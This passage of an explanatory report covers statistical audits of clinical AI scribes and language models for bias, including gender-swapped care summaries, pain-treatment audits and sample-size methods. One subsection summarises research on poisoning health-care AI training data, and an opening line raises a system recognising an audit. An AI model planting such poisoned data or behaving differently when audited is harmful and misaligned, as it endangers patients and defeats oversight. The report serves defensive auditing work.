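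This check fails if the system recognises the realistic recordings too, so the auditor should also compare the audit's omission rate with the rate in a sample of notes from real consultations. Real patients differ from scripted ones, so a discrepancy would be a reason to investigate rather than proof that the system had recognised the audit.

### Poisoned training data in health care

Realistic audits risk putting invented patients into the data that developers use to train other models. An attacker might also deliberately add false or altered examples to a model's training data. This is called data poisoning, and it can plant a trigger without changing the software's code.

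Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), reviewed 41 security studies and used them to build eight hypothetical attacks on medical AI. In some, hospital staff with routine access alter images, records or the feedback that developers use to adjust a model. In others, the bad data come from one hospital in a group that trains a shared model, or from a supplier whose model many hospitals use. In one scenario, fake patients' scripted visits pass through an AI scribe into medical records, and from there into other models. The researchers have low confidence in this scenario and know of no precedent. An auditor's fictitious consultations could still take the same route, so the auditor should arrange to have them deleted before anyone trains a model on them.

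The researchers conclude from published experiments that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough for an attack, however large the dataset. Their opening illustration uses 250 images in a million, or 0.025%. They estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, but their estimates vary by scenario. The shortest is 3 to 6 months, for a system that schedules operations, and the longest is 3 to 5 years, for one that helps allocate organs. These are judgements about hypothetical attacks, since the researchers had no real cases to time.

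They expect detection to be slow partly because errors that affect one demographic group can resemble existing inequalities in care. Privacy rules can also prevent investigators from comparing records across patients and hospitals. A paired audit with invented records avoids the privacy problem and can begin before any patient is harmed, but the auditor still has to include the affected group among the attributes tested.

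Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with those of its earlier versions and of other suppliers' models, then having clinicians review the disagreements. Nobody has validated this for the attacks they describe. The other models would provide an outside standard, as the CDC guideline could have for the pain alert, but a model trained on the same poisoned data might give the same wrong answer.

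## Care records summarised with the patient's gender swapped

Practice Fusion's programmers wrote the conditions for the pain alert by hand, but a language model can learn a similar condition. Care services in Britain and the United States use such models to summarise long case files, and Rickman tested whether the summaries changed with the patient's gender. Of the two newer models tested, one treated men and women alike, while the other described women's needs more mildly than those of otherwise identical men.

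### Making and checking the pairs

Social workers at a London local authority wrote the records between 2010 and 2020. Rickman took the "pen portrait" in which a social worker describes a person's needs for each of 3,046 older people receiving care. Of these texts, 2,030 were at least 200 words long. Rickman then removed duplicates, texts of more than 500 words (which overloaded the available computer), and texts that would not describe a comparable situation with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

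Llama 3, a model from Meta, made the gender-swapped copies. It first corrected the spelling and punctuation of each text, then rewrote the corrected text with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". A program split both versions into sentences and counted the words in each, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman". Rickman discarded every pair whose counts did not match. This left 617 pairs, 361 from records about women and 256 from records about men. The patients' average age was 82.5.

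If Llama 3 had replaced "severe" with "serious" while changing the gender, matching word counts would not have revealed it. This matters because Llama 3 was also one of the models under test. A hidden difference is less likely, however, because the health terms that Rickman later counted appeared equally often in the male and female texts, and the texts did not differ significantly on two measures of emotional tone.

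Four models then summarised all 1,234 texts. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024, while Meta's BART and Google's T5 date from 2019 and served as a benchmark. All four are small and old by current standards, so the results are better evidence about the method than about the models in today's products. Each model summarised every text six times, using five different limits between 50 and 300 tokens and once with no limit, which produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries.

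### Differences between the summaries

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, but Gemma showed many. The table gives some of Gemma's totals across all six length limits.

| Term in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
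| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

In one pair, both summaries describe an 84-year-old who lives alone. The man has a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's summary reads: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A care manager who saw only these two sentences could reasonably conclude that only the man needed help.

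The word "text" appears so often for women because Gemma tended to open women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and men's summaries by describing the person. In a summary limited to 50 tokens, opening with the document leaves less room for facts, which may explain some of the lost detail. However, Rickman found no sign that the gender difference in tone depended on the length limit.

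These effects are differences of degree. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so "complex" appeared in at most 4.5% of the men's and 2.8% of the women's. Someone comparing a few pairs by eye could easily have missed the pattern. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms for men, and Llama 3 used 0.6% more for women. The test detected Gemma's gap, so it would probably have detected one of the same size in Llama 3.

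The older models' summaries differed less consistently between men and women. From the same record, T5 wrote "He is fine" about the man and "She was dishevelled" about the woman. BART used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. The difference is not statistically significant, but Rickman points out that a single sentence about unwise decisions could affect how a care professional treats an individual patient.

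Rickman ran the models at their default settings, where answers vary from run to run, and did not send them the same text twice under the same limit. The study therefore does not directly measure the noise floor. Llama 3 provides an indirect measure, because it summarised the same pairs under the same procedure without producing a gap, and a flaw in the procedure would probably have affected both newer models. The main results also held for about 400 synthetic case notes, which Rickman published with the code so that others could repeat the analysis.

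Results without a gap, such as Llama 3's, are rare in published work. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025) reviewed 24 studies that had appeared by July 2024 and found that 22 reported bias. Omar, Sorin and colleagues warned in it that researchers are less likely to publish negative results. Testing several models on the same pairs reduces this problem, because the paper then covers models without a gap as well as those with one.

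Local authorities allocate care according to need, so a woman could receive less help if her summary makes her needs sound milder. Rickman did not test whether this happens. Such a test would require giving the paired summaries to care managers and comparing their decisions.

### Omission or invention

If the man's summary mentions delirium and the woman's does not, the model may have left the diagnosis out of hers or invented it for his. Auditors can find out which by checking both summaries against the original record.

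Rickman searched the records and all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms, which gave 1,599,264 chances to find an invented diagnosis. The search found 18 diagnoses in summaries that were not in the records, 11 for women and 7 for men. Even if Gemma had produced all 18, they could not explain why it used 674 more physical health terms for men, because there were too few and most were in women's summaries. The remaining explanation is that Gemma omitted details about women or stated them less specifically. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" where the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications".

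The check covers only named diagnoses, so it would not have caught an invented statement that a woman was independent. The larger number of health terms for men may partly reflect repetition, since a summary that mentions dementia twice adds two to the count. An auditor can tell these possibilities apart by checking each fact in the record against each summary.

### Scoring free text

The most direct way to compare two summaries is to check which subjects they cover. Rickman read a sample of the records and chose four themes: physical health, mental health, physical appearance, and subjective language such as "rude". Llama 3 and Gemma listed the relevant terms in the records, Rickman removed the irrelevant ones by hand, and a program counted the rest in every summary. These counts show which subjects received less attention, but differences between individual words can cancel out within a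 theme. For example, BART used mental health terms about equally often for both genders, but used "emotional" more for women and "anxious" more for men.

Counting every word can expose differences that nobody thought to put on a list, such as Gemma's use of "text". But it requires thousands of statistical tests, and some will produce false discoveries. Rickman therefore accepted a word only if it passed two tests. One compared the totals for men and women, with an adjustment for the number of tests, and the other compared the counts within each record. This strict rule will also reject some real differences.

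Sentiment software rates how positive or negative a text sounds. Rickman considered three such measures and first ran each on the original male and female texts, which should have received the same scores. One measure, based on a model called DistilBERT, scored them differently because it was reacting to gender itself, so Rickman discarded it. Any scoring tool needs this check, because a biased tool can show a gap that the system being tested did not produce.

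The two remaining measures, Regard and SiEBERT, had a correlation of only 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Longer summaries scored as more positive on Regard but more negative on SiEBERT. Gemma's summaries of women scored as more positive than its summaries of men on both measures, which supports the finding that they differed but does not show who was worse off. In one pair, the man's summary described a "serious fall and fractured bone" where the woman's mentioned only her "current situation", so hers sounds more positive even though his is more likely to get him help.

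Checking the note against a list of facts directly measures the information lost. The list should come from the script or transcript, because clinician-written notes are an unreliable reference. In their companion paper on AI judges, Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

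Their two checklist methods show how scoring errors affect a comparison. Let s be the share of incomplete notes that a scorer flags, f the share of complete notes that it flags by mistake, and p the true omission rate. The scorer then reports a rate of sp + f(1 − p), and the difference between two groups becomes

measured gap = (s − f) × true gap.

The better method had a detection rate of 36.9% and flagged 6.2% of complete notes, so it would shrink a true gap of 10 points to about 3. The other method had a detection rate of 24.6% and flagged 2.7% of complete notes, so it would shrink the same gap to about 2. These estimates assume that the scorer's error rates are the same for both groups. If they differ, the scorer can also produce a gap where none exists.

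A paired audit should do better than this, since the auditor already knows which facts to look for. But Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they traced through their notes appeared in more than one place, and both methods failed when a fact was missing from its usual section but appeared elsewhere. The scorer therefore has to read the whole note before marking a fact as missing.

Graders need a written rubric to judge how much each detail matters. When two AI models graded importance without one, their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66. The second comparison used different models and items, so the rubric may not account for the whole increase.

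### Tests of commercial AI scribes

Rickman tested models that anyone can download. A commercial scribe adds speech recognition, a note template and instructions that the supplier keeps private, so the whole product needs testing.

Fox and colleagues examined notes from three scribe products and found at least one error in 31.3% of them. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication, and two products recorded physical examinations during telephone consultations. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in evidence that scribes need checking. However, they published their prompts and all 618 errors that survived review. An independent clinician reviewed 12 of the errors without knowing which items the reviewing models had accepted, and agreed that all 12 were errors.

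The census varied the product and kept the patient the same, so it is not evidence about unequal treatment. The researchers also chose not to look for biased language. A paired audit is less sensitive than a census to how strict the reviewers are, because it applies one standard to both notes. But a standard that passes or fails nearly every note would still make a difference between the pair hard to detect, and under the census's lenient instruction, 97% of a sample of notes contained an error.

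Several other studies tested scribes without changing an attribute of the patient. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played the same recordings of eight acted consultations to seven products, and omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a research letter, used a script containing deliberate interpreting mistakes, more than half of which reached the notes of two products. An auditor can therefore plant a specific detail in a consultation and trace it into the note.

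Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026) came closest to a paired audit in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*. They turned transcripts of five consultations into scripts and had the same words read in different accents, mostly by synthetic voices. The scribe's error totals did not differ significantly with the patient's or the doctor's accent. According to HealthManagement.org's *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, this part of the study covered 70 consultations with one product. Seven accents and two speaking roles leave about five consultations for each combination, so the study could have detected only a large difference.

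The same researchers asked actors to repeat four scenarios with five patient personalities, and again found no significant difference. This comparison was less controlled, because actors playing anxious and relaxed patients use different words. The researchers also tested the scribe on recordings of people with speech impairments. Recognition was almost perfect for speakers with a cleft palate but much worse for those with a phonological impairment, which affects how a person organises speech sounds. These recordings were not medical consultations, so the scribe produced transcripts but no notes.

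Observational studies can suggest attributes to test. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no differences in summary quality by patients' age, background or education, but found lower quality when patients switched between languages. The comparison was between different patients in different consultations, so something other than the switching may explain the result. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI documentation, reports that most published evaluations of scribes have covered English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations.

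### A paired audit of a deployed scribe

The auditor begins by writing several consultation scripts with clinicians. Each script needs more facts than the scribe is likely to keep. Draper and colleagues found that consultations of about 5 and 11 minutes produced summaries of similar length, which suggests that products have a target length and drop more from longer conversations. The scripts also need to be hard enough to cause some errors, because one that the scribe always records perfectly can't reveal a difference between patients. In the same study, the headache scenario had a median of zero errors and the rash scenario a median of five.

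Before the first run, the auditor chooses which symptoms to score. They should be ones that would affect treatment, because many omissions are trivial. Four doctors rated the errors in the seven-product test, and only 5.3% of omissions reached the top two of five severity levels. In the example of the cough, tiredness and weight loss, the weight loss would matter most, since it might lead a doctor to order urgent tests.

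The auditor then changes only the attribute being tested. To vary the insurer, the auditor can record the consultation once and splice in a sentence naming either company A or company B, so that every other sound is identical. Gender is harder to vary because it is audible in the patient's voice. Synthetic voices can read the same script at the same pace. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* offers some support for using them, because human and synthetic accents gave similar error totals.

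The auditor must also check that the scribe registered the cue. The products in the census invented a patient's name or sex in 34 of the 142 consultations. If a script is about a woman but the note calls her "he", the pair has not tested the intended attribute. The auditor should report such notes separately, because dropping them without comment could hide an effect.

The auditor then runs both versions of each recording through the scribe repeatedly, in random order and close together in time. Detecting a smaller gap requires more runs. Repeated runs of the same recording show how much the scribe's output varies by chance, a baseline that Rickman's study lacked. They also show whether the scribe omits a symptom occasionally for everyone or regularly for one group.

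The product version and settings, including the template and language, should stay the same throughout the test. Fox and colleagues collected some of their notes in June 2026 and the rest in August, with no version numbers to show whether the products had changed in between. A hospital buying a scribe has more leverage than an outside researcher and can ask the supplier to freeze the version during the test and identify it in writing. If the supplier refuses, processing the same control recording at the start and end of each session can help detect changes.

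To blind the scorers, an assistant removes the insurer's name (or, if the attribute is gender, replaces names and pronouns) and shuffles the notes. Two scorers then independently mark each chosen symptom, and a third settles disagreements.

| Score | Rule | Example for a loss of six kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The note keeps the symptom and the detail that makes it important | "Has lost 6 kg" |
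| Softened | The note mentions it in vaguer or milder terms | "Some change in weight" |
| Missing | The note does not mention it anywhere | No reference to weight |

The middle category matters because much of Gemma's bias consisted of euphemism. A scorer who recorded only whether a summary mentioned illness would have given "health complications" the same mark as delirium and a chest infection. Scorers should also flag notes that deny a symptom the patient reported. The census found such cases. One note recorded no swelling or redness, although the patient had complained of inflamed knees and the examination had confirmed both.

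If an AI model does the scoring, the auditor should test it first, as Rickman tested the sentiment measures. The auditor takes a set of finished notes, changes only the attribute and checks that the scores stay the same. The auditor also removes a symptom from some notes and measures how often the scorer detects the omission.

When the product also provides a transcript, scoring it helps to locate the fault. If the weight loss is missing from the transcript, the speech recognition failed. If it is in the transcript but not in the note, the model left it out when writing the note. An accent would be more likely to cause a speech recognition failure, and an insurer's name would be more likely to cause an omission from the note.

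According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England's guidance already requires an organisation that adopts a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to keep auditing its own documentation. But an overall rate cannot show whether a scribe treats groups unequally. A scribe that omits a key symptom from 12% of all notes might omit it from 12% of the notes for each group, or from 6% for one and 18% for the other.

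### Scoring the draft before the clinician edits it

A clinician normally corrects the scribe's draft before signing it, and the signed note can differ from the draft for reasons unrelated to the scribe. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, approved. At least one of 251 terms that can stigmatise patients appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the final ones. Clinicians added a term in 5,453 sections and removed one in 3,307.

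The word list was broad. The most common match in the drafts was "control", which made up about a third of the total and is often harmless in a medical note. Each pair consisted of a draft and its edited version for the same patient, so the comparison cannot show whether the scribe or the clinicians treated some groups of patients worse. It does show that an auditor who scored only final notes could blame the scribe for wording that a clinician had added.

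Doctors' edits can also hide a fault in the scribe. Suppose the scribe leaves the weight loss out of 10% of drafts for company A's patients and 20% for company B's. If doctors restore it in half of the incomplete notes, the final rates are 5% and 10%, and the gap falls from 10 points to 5 even though the scribe's behaviour has not changed. A doctor in a hurry might restore nothing. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described correcting wrong pronouns and statements that the scribe attributed to the wrong person. An auditor who saw only the corrected notes would not learn how often the scribe made these mistakes.

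There is also no good evidence that doctors reliably catch what is missing. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many of the errors in their census a clinician would have noticed before signing. Their companion paper cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

The final note still matters because the next doctor reads it. An auditor with enough time can therefore have clinicians edit the drafts as they normally would, then score both the drafts and the final notes. A gap between the groups in the drafts comes from the scribe. If the gap is wider in the final notes, the editing has added to it, because clinicians either restored more missing facts for one group or removed more correct ones for the other.

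## A pain-treatment audit of 24 model configurations, and how many pairs an audit needs

Rickman found that one model described women's care needs more mildly than men's. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran a much larger audit and found almost no sign that language models treat patients' pain unequally. How reassuring this is depends on how small a difference the audit could have detected.

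American doctors give patients from racial and ethnic minorities less treatment for pain than they give non-Hispanic White patients. In one emergency department, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men who reported similar pain. Models could have learned the same patterns from their training data, so there was good reason to audit them.

### Eight patients, 56 cases and 24 configurations

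Each case described a patient in pain, and the researchers presented it with eight identities, one for each combination of race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and sex. One version of the prompt stated the patient's race and sex, and another gave only a name. The model rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. The researchers then compared each of the other seven identities with the White man in the same case.

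Study 1 tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on six cases. The researchers drafted the cases with an AI model and then edited them. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the models repeated that number every time, so their answers could not show bias. The researchers therefore replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour.

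Study 2 covered 24 configurations of 17 models. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, where reasoning is the working that some models write out before answering. All 24 configurations answered the six cases, and 17 of them also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinician. The Q-Pain outcomes were the pain rating, whether the model offered an opioid and whether it chose the higher dose. The proprietary models were small and inexpensive, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not hold for their developers' strongest models.

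Study 2 included 1,386 comparisons between identities, and none remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points.

The models differed far more from one another. For the White man, the share of responses recommending the high dose ranged from 6% to 93%. A compressed copy of Gemma 3 on the researchers' computer chose the high dose in 6% of responses, while a less compressed copy of the same model from a cloud provider chose it in 31%. The software around the two copies also differed, so compression may not be the cause. Either way, a hospital can't rely on an audit of a different configuration from the one it uses.

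### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

An audit may find no difference because none exists or because the audit was too small to detect one. In Study 1, Gemma 3 recommended a strong opioid 10 percentage points less often for Black women than for White men when the prompt stated race and sex. This difference was not significant (p = 0.37), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 23 points less often to 3 points more often, so the data were compatible with both a serious disparity and no disparity.

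An equivalence test starts by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, rather than zero as in a standard test, and the researcher has to show that the data rule this out. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. Each test allows a 5% error rate, so in practice the researcher checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

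For pain ratings, Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point, half the change that earlier research on chronic pain had found to matter to patients. All 574 differences in ratings passed. The researchers considered this margin generous and also tried a quarter of a point, which 237 of the 238 Q-Pain differences met.

The evidence on opioids was weaker. Study 1 could not show equivalence within 10 points for any model, because its confidence intervals extended to differences of 20 points or more. On Q-Pain, 229 of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were within 10 points, but only 170 were within 5. A 10-point margin is wide for this decision, since a model could deny opioids to one patient in ten because of race and still fall within it.

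Passing an equivalence test also means little if the outcome hardly varies. The smallest model, Llama 3.2, gave each of the six cases a fixed pain rating, whoever the patient was. In nine of the 17 Q-Pain configurations, the model offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room to favour anyone over him. The clinician's reference answer was a low dose of an opioid in all 50 cases, so the audit could not show whether models withhold opioids fairly when they should withhold them.

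An auditor should choose the margin before seeing any results, since almost any difference fits within a wide enough margin. Young and Matthews added the equivalence tests after a first draft of Study 1 and did not preregister either study. They describe all their analyses as exploratory.

### The noise floor and the random seed

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise floor for clinical decisions by taking 16 fictitious patients through a sequence of steps from triage to documentation, ten times each, without changing anything. In the main model tested, two runs for the same patient disagreed 8.7% of the time across six yes-or-no decisions.

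The noise floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution about a controlled substance. The prompt gave no criteria for the second decision, which may have caused some of the disagreement. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Neither size nor developer predicted a model's floor, so auditors have to measure it on the system they are testing.

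An early pilot with four patients shows why the floor matters. When the researchers repeated the original description, 5 of 24 decisions changed. That is only one fewer than the 6 that changed when they switched the description to a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Without the repeat runs, those 6 changes might have looked like bias. The researchers had accidentally reworded one prompt in the reference runs, which may have inflated both counts.

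It is tempting to conclude that a system is fair if changing the attribute alters its answers no more often than repeating the same input does. Bellibatlu and colleagues show algebraically why this is a mistake. If a scribe omits a symptom with probability p, two runs of the same recording will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because either run can be the one with the omission. If the probability is p₀ for company A's patients and p₁ for company B's, a run from each will disagree with probability

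p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = (average of the two noise floors) + (p₁ − p₀)².

The insurer raises the disagreement rate only by the square of the difference it makes to the omission rate, so a small effect is very hard to detect. Suppose the scribe omits the weight loss from 10% of notes for company A and 15% for company B. The two noise floors are 18% and 25.5%, which average 21.75%, and the notes in a pair disagree 22% of the time. Even if the auditor knew the floors exactly, detecting the extra 0.25 percentage points would take more than 200,000 pairs.

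Using the noise floor for only one company can also mislead. An auditor who measured it only for company B would get 25.5%, and the pairs would appear to disagree *less* often than chance even though the scribe treats the two groups differently.

In Young and Matthews' Q-Pain results, changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than repeating the prompt did, by a median of half a percentage point. For a yes-or-no decision, this excess is the square of the shift in the probability of a yes, so half a point corresponds to a typical shift of about 7 points per case (0.07² ≈ 0.005). The direction of the differences is much more informative than how often answers change.

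Auditors can remove some noise by using the same *random seed*, the number that determines a model's random draws, for both prompts in a pair. If the prompts differ only in the patient's race, the model will often give the same answer to both, and any remaining difference is more likely to come from race. On a Q-Pain prompt that stated race and sex, one model, Ministral 3, changed its pain rating half the time when the researchers repeated the prompt with a new seed, but only 10% of the time when they kept the seed and changed the patient's identity.

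The 10% and 50% figures aren't directly comparable because the shared seed removed noise from only one of them. When both identity and seed changed, the rating again changed half the time, so identity had little effect on how often the rating changed.

Reusing the seed made no clear difference for half of the 22 configurations that accepted one, including all those with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. This is probably because one different word early in a long chain of reasoning changes everything that follows. Some providers do not accept a seed, and the buyer of a commercial scribe may have no way to set one.

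Another way to reduce noise is to run each input several times and take the majority answer. With five runs per input, Bellibatlu and colleagues removed 39% of the noise in their main model. However, a doctor uses the answer from a single run, so an audit of majority answers tests a different system from the one the doctor uses.

### Why cases matter more than repetitions

Repeating a case many times is easy, but it provides no information about other cases. With race and sex stated, Study 1 had 30 pairs for each comparison, from six cases with five seeds each. If something about a broken leg leads a model to favour men, all five pairs from that case will show it, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence about how the model treats pain in general.

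In Study 2, Young and Matthews therefore averaged the differences within each case and tested the averages. If identity has no effect, each average is equally likely to be positive or negative. Six cases have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs. The strongest possible results are the two patterns in which all six averages are positive or all six are negative. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031, however many times the researchers repeat each case.

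This p-value is too large to be significant after correcting for seven comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.007. An auditor would need at least nine cases to reach that threshold, because the smallest possible p-value with nine is 2/512, or about 0.004. Study 2 therefore relies mainly on the 50 Q-Pain cases.

The number of cases also limits precision. If an auditor runs m pairs on each of k cases, the variance of the estimated gap is

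τ²/k + σ²/(km),

where τ is how much the true gap varies between cases and σ is the random variation of a single pair. More repetitions shrink only the second term. Suppose τ is 10 percentage points and σ is 47, roughly its value in the scribe example.

| Cases | Pairs per case | Total pairs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 4.1 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 2.3 |

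Ten times as many repetitions barely improve the estimate, while spreading the original 600 pairs over 60 cases halves the error. Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that the number of cases mattered when they measured noise. Their noise floor fell from 13.6% with the first four patients to 8.7% with the larger set of 16.

Repeating one script is still enough to show that an effect exists in that script. If a scribe omits weight loss more often for company B in a thousand runs of the script, the auditor has shown that the insurer affects the note, which would be a serious finding even if it appeared in no other script. An auditor needs many cases to estimate the size of the effect across a clinic's patients, or to argue that there is none.

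### McNemar's test and the number of pairs

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is the standard test for the direction of the differences when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose the scribe omits the weight loss from 10% of company A's notes and 15% of company B's, and the pairs divide as follows.

| | Company B's note omits it | Company B's note includes it |
|---|---|---|
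| **Company A's note omits it** | 8% | 2% (c) |
| **Company A's note includes it** | 7% (b) | 83% |

The omission rates are 8% + 2% for company A and 8% + 7% for company B. Subtracting them cancels the 8%, so the gap is b − c, or 5 points. Pairs in which both notes omit the symptom, or both include it, do not affect the gap.

If the insurer makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. Let N_b be the number of pairs in which only company B's note omits the symptom, and N_c the number in which only company A's does. Score the first kind +1 and the second −1. The total is N_b − N_c, and if the coin is fair its variance is the number of tosses, N_b + N_c. The test statistic is therefore

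(N_b − N_c)² / (N_b + N_c),

which exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of audits if there is no effect. When there are only a few discordant pairs, the auditor should use exact coin-toss probabilities instead.

The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command for planning such tests, gives an example from a survey of 433 American men about their votes in 2004 and 2008. Of these men, 54 switched from the Republicans to the Democrats and 16 switched the other way. The statistic is 38²/70, or 20.6, which is strong evidence of a shift. The 363 men who voted for the same party both times do not affect the statistic.

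The same scores show how many pairs an auditor needs. Score a pair 0 if its two notes agree. The average score per pair is then b − c, and the variance is b + c − (b − c)². If there were no effect, the variance would be b + c. With n pairs, the result is significant if the average score exceeds z₁√((b + c)/n), where z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true gap must exceed it by z₂ = 0.84 standard errors:

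b − c = z₁√((b + c)/n) + z₂√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Solving for n gives

n = [z₁√(b + c) + z₂√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)².

In the table above, b is 0.07 and c is 0.02, so the auditor needs about 280 pairs. If the two notes in a pair were statistically independent, b would be 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135 and c would be 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085. The gap would still be 5 points, but the additional discordant pairs would make it harder to detect, so the auditor would need about 690 pairs.

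The realistic figure depends on the audit's design. If each pair comes from a different script, a difficult script will often result in both notes omitting the weight loss, so the outcomes will be correlated as in the table. If the auditor repeats one script without controlling the seed, the two runs in each pair are independent and the higher figure applies.

These calculations assume that the scorer makes no mistakes. Fox and colleagues tested two AI checklist methods, and even the better one missed most omissions. With that method, the audit that needs 690 independent pairs under perfect scoring would need about 6,000.

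Showing equivalence can take more pairs than finding a gap. Suppose the scribe omits the weight loss from 10% of notes for both companies, and the runs are independent. For an 80% chance of showing that the gap is less than 5 percentage points, the auditor needs about 620 pairs, and for less than 2 points, about 3,900.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who tests 50 attributes at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms even if the system treats everyone alike. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes the threshold 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarms at or below 5%. In the formula, z₁ rises from 1.96 to 3.29. The table gives the approximate number of pairs needed for 80% power.

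| Omission rates | Outcomes within a pair | Pairs for one attribute | Pairs for each of 50 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 13% | Independent | 1,780 | 3,870 |
| 10% and 15% | Independent | 690 | 1,500 |
| 10% and 15% | Correlated (b = 0.07, c = 0.02) | 280 | 610 |
| 10% and 30% | Independent | 65 | 140 |

Testing 50 attributes with 610 pairs each would take 61,000 runs. This is feasible for a model that reads text, but a scribe that listens to ten-minute consultations in real time would need more than a year of continuous audio. The auditor could instead screen every attribute with 280 pairs at the ordinary 5% level, then retest the few that stand out with fresh runs. The two-stage design would need about half as many pairs, but the auditor could miss a real effect at either stage.

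Young and Matthews used two less severe corrections. The Holm method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/7, the second with 0.05/6 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. They applied it separately to each set of seven identity comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It ranks all 1,386 p-values in the same way and finds the largest one that does not exceed 0.05 × rank/1,386. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as discoveries. An isolated finding would need a p-value below about 0.00004.

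Six comparisons passed the first test and none passed the second. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than the White man's, or offered the Black patient an opioid more often. Four of the six came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Chance could account for about six findings. The six came from five of the 102 sets of seven comparisons in the Q-Pain results. The Holm method allows each set a 5% chance of a false alarm, so up to about five sets could contain one. But chance doesn't easily explain why all six findings point the same way. When the prompt stated the patient's race, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher on average than White patients', by a median of 0.03 points. Developers train their models on similar data, so these 15 results are not independent. The effect may be real, but it is too small to matter for a patient.

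The appropriate correction depends on the claim. A researcher making a general statement about language models should correct for all 1,386 comparisons. A hospital that uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would reasonably care about the findings for that model, and could confirm or refute them by testing it again on new cases.

Corrections also do not remove errors that several comparisons share. In Study 1, when the prompt gave only a name, Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for all seven other identities than for White men. Most of this difference came from low ratings for one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. Because all seven comparisons used the same White men as a reference, the low ratings for that name shifted them all and made the difference look like a consistent pattern.

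Varying several attributes at once can reduce the number of runs. In a factorial design, the auditor might create recordings for every combination of two insurers, two age groups and two sexes. Every run then contributes to all three comparisons. The design can also reveal a trigger that combines attributes, such as company B with an age over 65. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2ᴷ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) gives methods for analysing such audits and calculating their sample size.

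### Matched and unmatched designs

Pairing does not always reduce the number of tests an audit needs. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, showed that the power of a matched audit depends on how often the two members of a pair receive the same outcome. Researchers rarely know this rate in advance, so they should choose sample sizes cautiously.

In a later chapter of Gaddis's handbook *Audit Studies* (2018), the same researchers compared matched audits with unmatched ones, in which each employer receives only one application. Their examples use a gap of 5 points and 90% power. A matched audit needs 603 employers if 85% of pairs agree, but 2,305 if only 55% agree. An unmatched audit never needs more than 2,100 in each group. They advise that matching is generally worthwhile when more than half of the pairs agree, but note exceptions.

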